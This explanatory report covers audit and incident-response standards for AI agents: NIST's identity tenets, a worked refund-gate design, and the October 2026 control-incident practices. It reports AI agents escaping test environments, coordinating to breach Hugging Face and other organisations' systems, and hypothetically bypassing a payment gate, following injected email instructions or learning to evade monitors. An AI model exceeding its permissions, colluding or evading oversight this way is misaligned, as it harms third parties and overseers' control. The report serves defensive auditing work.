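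The law firm Reed Smith notes that the guidance focuses on systems of several agents, each with its own model, tools, permissions and memory. This focus is useful because permissions that are safe for each agent alone can be unsafe in combination. Suppose one agent can read customers' addresses and another can send email, but neither can do both. If they can exchange messages, together they can send an address to a stranger. An auditor who reviewed each agent separately would find nothing wrong, so the auditor has to examine what they can do together.

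The National Law Review reports that NIST's October practices for incidents also call for least privilege and strict lists of the network addresses an agent may contact. Such a list would limit the harm the two agents could do, provided it also covered email.

### The ten design tenets

NIST published ten principles for agent identity on 27 October 2026, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). They apply to both companies' and consumers' agents. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises their combined requirements. The table lists the elements of that summary, which do not match the ten principles one to one, and suggests how the shop and its auditor might apply each.

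| Element of the tenets | At the shop | What an auditor could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent has an identity distinct from the people and systems it works for | the refund agent has its own credentials | whether the payment records name the agent or a member of staff |
| It is traceable to whoever launched it | each running copy has a recorded owner | whether staff can name the owner of a copy chosen at random |
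| Its access is minimal | it can open only the order it is working on | an attempt to open another order |
| Its access is temporary | its token expires after ten minutes | a request with an expired token |
| Its access is revocable | staff can cancel the token early | the time until the gate refuses the token |
| People become involved when the stakes rise | a supervisor approves refunds above $50 | a $60 request |
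| What it may do is separate from what it decides to try | the limit is in the gate, outside the model | an attempt to change the limit with the agent's credentials |
| Its actions go into a tamper-evident record that it cannot alter | the gate writes the log | an attempt to edit an entry with the agent's credentials |

All of these are agent-specific, since they concern authority and action. They are also easier to test directly than the AI RMF's subcategories on scope and oversight. But the shop set the figures in the table itself. Organisations are meant to apply the tenets according to the risk of an agent's transactions, its environment, and the data and tools it can use. Another shop could decide that week-long tokens were adequate, and an assessor who disagreed would have to argue about the risk instead of pointing to a limit.

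Some attacks require several of the tenets at once. Biometric Update gives the example of the "confused deputy", a program with legitimate authority that an outsider tricks into using it for him. Suppose a man emails the shop about order 5512, which belongs to somebody else, and persuades the refund agent to send him the delivery address. Stopping this takes four things:

- Delegation information shows that the agent is working on this man's request.
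- Least privilege limits the agent to his orders for as long as it does so.
- Policy separation keeps that limit outside the model, so nothing in his email can change it.
- A deterministic decision, meaning that the same request always gets the same answer, ensures that he gains nothing by rephrasing his email and trying again.

If the order database has no information about whom the agent is working for, the other measures can't help much. Each request looks routine because it comes from a valid agent and concerns a real order.

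#### Where current standards fall short

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet, according to Biometric Update. NIST's August post suggests that the main weaknesses are in passing delegation details between agents, for which standards are still in development, and in tying a consumer agent's credentials to its user's identity, which the industry body FIDO is at an early stage of studying. The OpenID Foundation (2026), whose members develop identity standards, also told NIST that people and agents expect fine-grained results from identity systems that are still maturing.

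Kantara, an identity industry group, doubts that extending existing frameworks will be enough. It had planned to extend its own framework for digital identity risks to cover agents, but concluded that they needed a separate one. An agent may exist for only a few seconds, and anyone with access to it can copy it. Kantara also describes "identity drift", in which an agent's capabilities change while its level of trust stays the same. For example, if a supplier replaces the refund agent's model, the agent may behave quite differently under the same name and permissions.

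The case for existing standards is fairly strong when an agent works within one company, such as a shop. The shop controls the agent, the gate and the log, and can issue a new identity to each copy or after each change of model. The case is weaker when a customer's assistant, the shop's agent and a courier's agent all take part in one refund, because no single organisation controls the whole chain.

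Auditors also face the problem that the field has not yet settled what evidence an agent should have to produce, and when. Biometric Update drew this conclusion from a conference talk in which Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, described the search for baseline requirements. The NCCoE plans to test the tenets in demonstrations and publish a practice guide with example systems. A company could copy one of these systems, but the guide would not provide certification.

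### One $180 refund, step by step

The following design shows how existing and emerging standards could be used together at the shop. A customer writes that her $180 coffee machine arrived broken. Under the limits in the shop's own profile, approval is needed for refunds above $50 and for any further refund on the same order.

The shop's system starts a copy of the refund agent and gives it a cryptographic identity through SPIFFE, so the gate can verify which program is making a request. The identity doesn't show that the program is behaving well, since an agent that has followed malicious instructions in an email still has it.

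The agent then needs delegated authority. The head of customer service has authorised it to propose refunds, and the shop's authorisation server issues a token for this case. With an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, the token can permit one refund on order 4471, of at most $180, to the original card, within ten minutes. An older kind of token might just permit "refunds". The server should take the order number from the shop's mail software, once that software has matched the sender to her order, because a malicious email could influence the number if the model chose it.

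The agent then sends the gate a request to refund $180. The gate forwards the request to a separate policy program, which applies the shop's rules and returns a decision. AuthZEN, a specification from the OpenID Foundation, standardises the exchange between the gate and the policy program, so the shop could replace one without rebuilding the other. The request is valid but above $50, so the policy program returns a decision to hold it.

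The supervisor sees the order, the customer's photo and the amount, and approves the refund. Her approval should cover only this refund to this card. If the agent changes the amount to $190, it needs a new approval. The gate must also repeat its checks after she approves, because a colleague may have refunded the same order by phone while the request was waiting. If more than ten minutes have passed, the agent also needs a new token.

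Finally, the gate sends the payment and writes a log entry:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Agent | refund agent, copy 17 |
| Authority | head of customer service; token for order 4471 |
| Request | $180 to the original card, 10:04 |
| Decision | hold, under rule version 12 |
| Approval | the supervisor's name and login record, 10:09 |
| Result | paid, with the payment service's reference number |

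To make the log tamper-evident, the gate can add to each entry a hash, a short code computed from the entry's content and the previous hash:

hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

eₙ is the new entry, and H is a function that gives a different code if anything in its input changes. If somebody later changes the $180 to $80, the codes for that entry and all later entries will no longer match. Somebody who controlled the whole log could still recompute every code or delete the latest entries, so the shop should regularly send the newest code to a system that neither the agent nor the gate can change.

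#### When the agent delegates part of the task

Suppose the customer reports a missing parcel instead, and the refund agent passes the search to the parcel-tracing agent. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, which would carry the details of the authorisation from agent to agent and narrow the authority at each step. The refund agent could pass on only permissions it holds itself. For example, it might allow the parcel-tracing agent only to read the delivery status of order 4471.

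This rule prevents an agent from granting authority it does not have, but it does not limit the total granted. An agent that may refund $50 without approval could pass that authority to ten others. Each grant would be within the original limit, but together the ten agents could refund $500. To prevent this, the shop would need to either ban agents from passing on refund authority or have the gate subtract every agent's refunds from a shared budget.

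### From a written objective to a rule that runs

The shop's control objective reads "Without approval, no refund exceeds $50 and the day's total does not exceed $3,000". A program can't apply that sentence until somebody has worked out the cases. The policy program might apply these checks in order and stop at the first that fits:

| Condition | Decision |
| --- | --- |
| The request does not come from the refund agent, or its token is invalid | refuse |
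| The card is not the one that paid for the order | refuse |
| This refund and earlier ones on the order exceed the price paid | refuse |
| A supervisor has approved this exact refund | allow |
| The amount exceeds $50, or the order has had a refund before | hold for approval |
| This refund would take the day's unapproved total above $3,000 | hold for approval |
| None of these | allow |

The order of the checks matters. If approval came first, a tired supervisor could send money to a stranger's card with one click. In the order above, even an approved refund can only go to the card used for the payment.

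The price paid must also come from the order database, and the day's total from the gate's own records. If the agent supplied these values, it could claim that the coffee machine cost $900, and the third check would compare the refund with an invented price.

An auditor can test such a rule with a short list of requests. A refund of $50 should go through, one of $50.01 should wait for approval, and one to a different card should fail even with approval. Because the policy program makes no probabilistic judgment, the same requests should get the same results under the same conditions, and the test does not need the thousands of repetitions that a test of the model's replies would. The test covers only requests that go through the gate.

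Koch's seven-part list is a systematic way to write rules like these. Using it, the shop would see that the table above lacks an owner and a definition of the log entry. His purchasing-agent example shows that a company can turn a broad requirement into specific checks, but it can't show how many mistakes or attacks those checks would prevent in use.

The translation also leaves out the shop's real concern, which is to pay customers who are owed money and nobody else. The rule doesn't require that the coffee machine was broken, so the gate could allow a thousand $2 refunds to people who had no claim and stay within every limit. The shop would have to find such errors by checking a sample of cases against the customers' evidence.

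Someone at the shop also has to be able to change the rule, for example when prices rise. Anyone who can replace $50 with $5,000 in the rule can defeat the gate without altering the agent, so the shop should require a second person to approve each change and keep the old versions. An auditor who finds "rule version 12" in the log can then look up what that version allowed, who wrote it and who approved it.

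## Autumn 2026: official guidance on agents that exceed their instructions

A refund gate limits only the requests that go through it. In the summer of 2026, several AI developers found that agents they were testing had got past similar limits and reached other organisations' systems. In October, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling such events.

### The incidents of 2026

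The best-documented case began in an OpenAI evaluation of its models' hacking ability. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another. According to The Space Lab's *Trump's White House Is Testing OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google* (2026), they escaped the test environment and compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure while trying to complete a benchmark. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

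The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

Accounts of the agents' aim differ. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises, in Arabic, an article sponsored by the security vendor BeyondTrust. It relays a report that the agents were looking for solutions to problems they could not solve, and that OpenAI's researchers blamed training that had rewarded such behaviour. If the researchers are right, a stronger test environment would contain the behaviour without removing its cause.

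Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity evaluation runs. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the production systems of three organisations. The exercises should have involved only practice targets. Some of the faulty evaluations dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). A breach could therefore have gone unnoticed for about three months.

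Lebanon24 reports a different count for an unnamed laboratory, six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. The six may be individual runs, whereas Anthropic counted organisations. At that rate, a random sample of 2,000 evaluations would have only an 8% chance of including an incident, so a test programme of the size that vendors of certified agents advertise could easily miss the problem.

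In a third case, a developer's agent reached the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without authorisation. Parnes (2026), a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, writes in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that Australia learned of this only after 84 days.

Johnson (2026) writes in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that Google and Meta also reported escapes, and that many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. This is a guess, but the companies' record of noticing escapes gives little reason to dismiss it.

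### Control incidents and near-misses

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published on 16 October 2026, defines an "SI control incident" as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The definition covers only policies, controls and measures that the operator imposed to define the agent's task or to ensure human oversight. An incident can happen during development, evaluation or ordinary use, and it need not affect anybody outside the organisation.

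An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If an agent follows a malicious instruction in an email, the agencies treat its action as instructed and the email as the primary cause, so the event is not primarily a control incident.

The agencies distinguish control incidents from cybersecurity incidents, which US law defines as events that jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system without lawful authority, or that violate security policies. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the incident rather than its target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server unprompted, but an agent can also cause a control incident without a break-in, for example by making an unauthorised payment.

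Suppose the shop pays $180 for a coffee machine that works well, but the payment bypasses the gate because the agent logged in to the payment service's website with an old password.

| | With an attacker | Without an attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What happened | a man's email contained hidden text telling the agent where to find the password and to pay him | a woman complained angrily; the gate held her refund, and the agent found the password and paid her to close the case |
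| Who directed the action | the man | nobody |
| Role of the shop's system | target | source |
| Classification | cybersecurity incident | control incident, and probably also a cybersecurity incident, because the agent violated a security policy |

The payment service's records would be the same in both versions. According to Lebanon24's summary, BeyondTrust objects to the definition because investigators usually don't know the agent's intent when an incident occurs, and have only an identity, its permissions and a log of actions. The objection is strong for the first hour, when the shop should cancel the password whatever the cause. The distinction matters more afterwards, because the shop needs better protection against hostile email in the first version, while in the second it has to ask whether every copy of the agent would do the same.

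Mistakes are harder to classify, even though the definition is clearly about agents. If the agent misread the returns policy and paid out $20,000 in refunds of under $50 each, it broke no spending limit. One assessor might call the returns policy an "implicit" limit on the agent's task, and another might call the event a malfunction. They could also disagree about what "significant" means.

A near-miss is an event that does not become a control incident but presents "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. If the agent had tried the old password the day after the shop changed it, no money would have moved. The shop would still have learned that its agent looks for ways past the gate, but not if it logged only payments.

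The threshold for a control incident is much lower than in earlier work on AI escaping control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, is about failures of human oversight with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". The lower threshold makes the term "control incident" more useful to a company that wants to learn from minor failures.

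### The ten practices

The ten practices fall into five stages. The agencies built them on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and SP 800-61, its guide to handling security incidents.

#### Prepare

The first practice, on technical controls, begins with least privilege and restricted network access. Several items go further and closely match what went wrong in the summer. The agencies advise operators to use infrastructure only once where possible and to limit communication between agents to intended channels, a limit that would rule out the message exchange METR found. They also advise operators to look for ways an agent could keep running or return after somebody stops it, above all by copying the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or running the model where nobody monitors it.

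Another item is for operators to design security "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Under this item, the shop's old password would count as a fault before any agent had used it.

The agencies say instructions to the agent should state its task and limits clearly. They also call for a control policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, infrastructure to enforce that policy automatically, and mechanisms to block or terminate an agent rapidly, though they don't define "rapidly".

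The second practice concerns people. An organisation should set criteria for recognising incidents and scoring their severity, and run drills. It should also open a channel for outsiders to report incidents, so that a company in Hugging Face's position knows whom to call. An auditor could send a test report through it and time the reply. The organisation should also work with independent outside auditors, and start or resume a training run, evaluation or deployment only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.

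#### Detect

The third practice is to monitor for unexpected activity, which first requires defining each agent's boundary and scope. The National Law Review lists four layers to watch: the model, the software around it, the computer it runs on and the network. The agencies also suggest canaries, decoys that reveal when an agent has gone outside its bounds. For example, the shop could add a fake order that belongs to no customer to its database. The refund agent would have no reason to open it, so a single lookup would raise an alarm.

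Under the fourth practice, operators test and protect the monitors themselves. Agents must not be able to reach the monitors or their logs, and operators should assume that a model's output may contain an attack on whatever program reads it.

Johnson reports that the agencies caution against relying only on AI to monitor AI. But METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI systems for this because of the volume of data. According to BeyondTrust figures reported by Lebanon24, coding agents made about 1.28 million requests to run commands in four weeks. At ten seconds each, reading them all would take more than 3,500 hours, or about 22 people working full time for those four weeks. Human reviewers will have to look at samples and alarms, so their oversight depends on how those are selected.

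#### Respond

The fifth practice is to collect and keep evidence when something goes wrong. This includes the model's weights, copies of the model saved during training, the test environment, network logs, and actions that the agent attempted but a control rejected. The logs should resist tampering and be complete enough to reconstruct what the agent did and the reasoning it recorded. People should verify the key facts, and any model that helps them should come from a different family than the one under investigation, because a model from the same family might have the same faults.

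The sixth practice is to shut down the affected runs automatically and pause similar agents, because other copies of the refund agent may reach the old password for the same reason the first one did. Operators should also have policies for shutting agents down when a monitor fails. If the refund log stopped working, the shop would stop the agent even with no sign of a bad refund. The remaining steps are to revoke every credential the agent accessed, rebuild the compromised systems, and close any hidden routes back in.

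Revoking credentials can be slow when somebody else issued them. Lebanon24 describes a leak at OpenCode, a company whose hosted service stored customers' keys to AI providers. Some users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Only the issuing provider could cancel a key, at the request of an account holder who might not know of the leak. BeyondTrust suggests measuring how quickly an organisation can list every credential a given agent can use, which an auditor could time.

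#### Recover

The seventh practice covers the restart. Operators rebuild from verified copies, repair or report the weaknesses the agent exploited, and confirm that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. They also verify that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

Replay is one of the most auditable ideas in the document. The shop could send the gate the exact sequence of requests that led to the wrongful refund and see whether any money moves. The test needs only the recorded requests, so it doesn't matter that the agent might behave differently the second time. If no money moves, the shop has fixed this route, but the test doesn't check any others.

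A further recommendation is that operators recover from incidents during training without reinforcing the behaviour that caused them or making later misbehaviour harder to detect. For instance, if a developer penalised a model each time a monitor caught it misbehaving, the model might learn to evade the monitor rather than to stop misbehaving.

#### Report

The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly. The operator should notify organisations whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if the agent used those systems only to reach something else, and give their investigators timelines and transcripts.

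After any report that the law requires, the agencies ask for voluntary reports of control incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA's AI security centre. These should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, because a report that a server was compromised would leave out most of what another developer could learn. The agencies also ask for public disclosure as early as feasible, where appropriate, which gives auditors no date to check. By contrast, a Senate bill would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents, according to The Vanguard USA. Australia waited about 84 days for news about Medicare.

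### Which objectives are new

The table compares the main objectives with the instruments from earlier sections.

| Objective in the October practices | New or restated? | Would an AIUC-1 audit already check it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents reach only what their tasks need | restates least privilege | yes |
| Logs allow investigators to reconstruct an agent's actions | mostly restated; keeping rejected actions and recorded reasoning is more specific | mostly, since AIUC-1 requires logs of actions |
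| Operators can terminate an agent | restates MANAGE 2.4 in the AI RMF | only weakly |
| Similar agents pause after an incident | new | no |
| Agents communicate only through intended channels | largely new | partly; it covers authentication between agents |
| Agents cannot interfere with their monitors | largely new; the identity tenets of 27 October contain a similar rule for logs | not clearly |
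| Outside auditors assess the controls | restated | yes, the audit is one |
| Nobody restarts an agent until tests show that containment works | new | no |
| Recovery does not teach the model to repeat or hide the behaviour | new | no |
| Operators report near-misses to government | new; the EU AI Act already requires incident reports from providers of the largest models | no |

Most of the restated material is in Preparation, while most of the additions concern what happens after an agent has exceeded its limits. *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), a Russian trade-press article, concludes that the document offers no fundamentally new methods of protection and combines existing ones into a checklist. This conclusion is fair for the guidance on access and logs, and even testing a repaired system before restarting it is ordinary practice in incident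 response. But recovery during training has no obvious counterpart in conventional software, so the conclusion is less fair there.

The joint guidance of May 2026 preceded the October practices, which the National Law Review wrongly calls the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about the risks of agents. The May guidance runs to 30 pages with more than 100 recommendations, according to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, and covers excessive privileges, insecure design and unexpected behaviour. It tells organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*. It would be more useful to a business choosing its first agent, while the October practices are more useful to a developer whose agent has just left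 its test environment.

### Voluntary, and written for developers

The practices are voluntary and aimed mainly at organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. CISA intends them especially for unreleased systems "with reduced safeguards", as quoted by The Vanguard USA. NIST, NSA and CISA write only that the practices "may also apply" to companies that deploy such agents. The shop could sensibly adopt the canary, the replay test and the outside reporting channel, but it has no model weights to preserve unless it runs its own model.

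The gap in severity scoring is more awkward because the agencies ask each organisation to score its own incidents but leave "Incident Severity Scores" to future work. They also say that whether some practices apply may depend on severity, so two developers could score the same incident differently and one could conclude that it had less to do. An auditor could check that each developer had followed its own scale, but would have no common scale for challenging the scores. The agencies have also not finished their advice on using AI systems to test the controls of critical systems by attacking them. For now, they would allow AI testers only where an out-of-scope action could not harm such systems.

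### Internal Report 8621 and the revision of SP 800-61

NIST has longer-term plans for handling incidents at organisations that merely use AI. Its Internal Report 8621 summarises a 14 May workshop and sets out the work that should follow. The main item is an update of SP 800-61, which NIST last revised in 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on Information Security Handbook Revision* (2026).

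MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering two parts. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. The refund that an attacker obtained by email would belong in Part A. Part B could cover the refund the agent paid on its own initiative and the $20,000 it paid after misreading the returns policy. Part B would then fill a gap that NIST's security overlays may leave.

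Workshop participants identified several problems that the new guidance would have to solve. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, conventional network and account monitoring may miss prompt injection or an agent's unauthorised actions. Isolating one computer may not contain an agent that has access to many connected services, so participants proposed containment based on what the agent is authorised to do. At the shop, this would mean cancelling the agent's tokens at the payment service and the order database as well as switching off its server.

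If the shop bought its agent, the supplier may hold the records that explain a refund, and the shop can't count on getting them unless the contract says so. Participants therefore wanted contracts to include audit rights, incident notification and commitments to preserve evidence. The records also contain customers' emails and addresses, so keeping everything for investigators conflicts with the duty to protect personal data. The National Law Review advises companies to resolve that conflict before an incident.

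Japan's AI Safety Institute similarly argues that existing frameworks such as SP 800-61 do not adequately address decisions whose reasons nobody can observe, or abnormal behaviour that nobody can control. It warns that an organisation that cannot tell how far an incident reaches may suspend far more than it needs to. For example, if both of the shop's agents used the same credentials, the shop would have to stop both.

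NIST also plans to review its guidance on logging and information sharing, and to set up a community where organisations exchange lessons. Task Group 8 of its AI consortium would discuss how to monitor and contain agents. The road map has no deadlines. Until NIST publishes a revised SP 800-61, auditors of deployed agents have a general guide to security incidents and a set of practices written mainly for laboratories.

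### Criticism and likely influence

Parnes argues that the October practices neglect the victims of these incidents, exclude prompt injection and lack an identity layer. The first criticism is partly unfair, since the eighth practice covers notifying and helping affected parties. But that practice depends entirely on the operator, and Hugging Face was harmed before the attacking agent's operator knew of the attack. Advice on how to test agents offers little help to an organisation that wants to detect someone else's agent on its own systems.

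Two vendors disagree about how well the guidance covers identity. Parnes finds the subject missing, while BeyondTrust, which sells identity security, considers it the document's greatest strength even though the agencies rarely use the word. Both have a point. The practices limit what an agent can reach and call for revoking its credentials, but the list of technical controls does not require each agent to have its own identity. The tenets that NIST published 11 days later do include that requirement.

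Critics cited by Johnson say that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few small organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, for outside auditing, and ask why the companies don't use established incident-response firms. The agencies call for "independent, external auditors" but set no test of competence or independence. A firm that knows how to investigate intrusions may know little about why a model misbehaves, so a serious incident probably needs both kinds of expertise. Senator Edward Markey's bill of September 2026 would create a five-member federal board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging AI risks, which would at least give the investigators a different source of funding.

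Members of Task Group 8 commented on the practices before publication, according to ExecutiveGov. Their involvement may make developers more willing to adopt the practices, but it isn't evidence that any has. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the practices to become a benchmark for whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably. They also expect the two new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. These predictions are plausible. For example, if an insurer asked the shop how many control incidents it had last year, the shop would have to decide whether the $20,000 counted.
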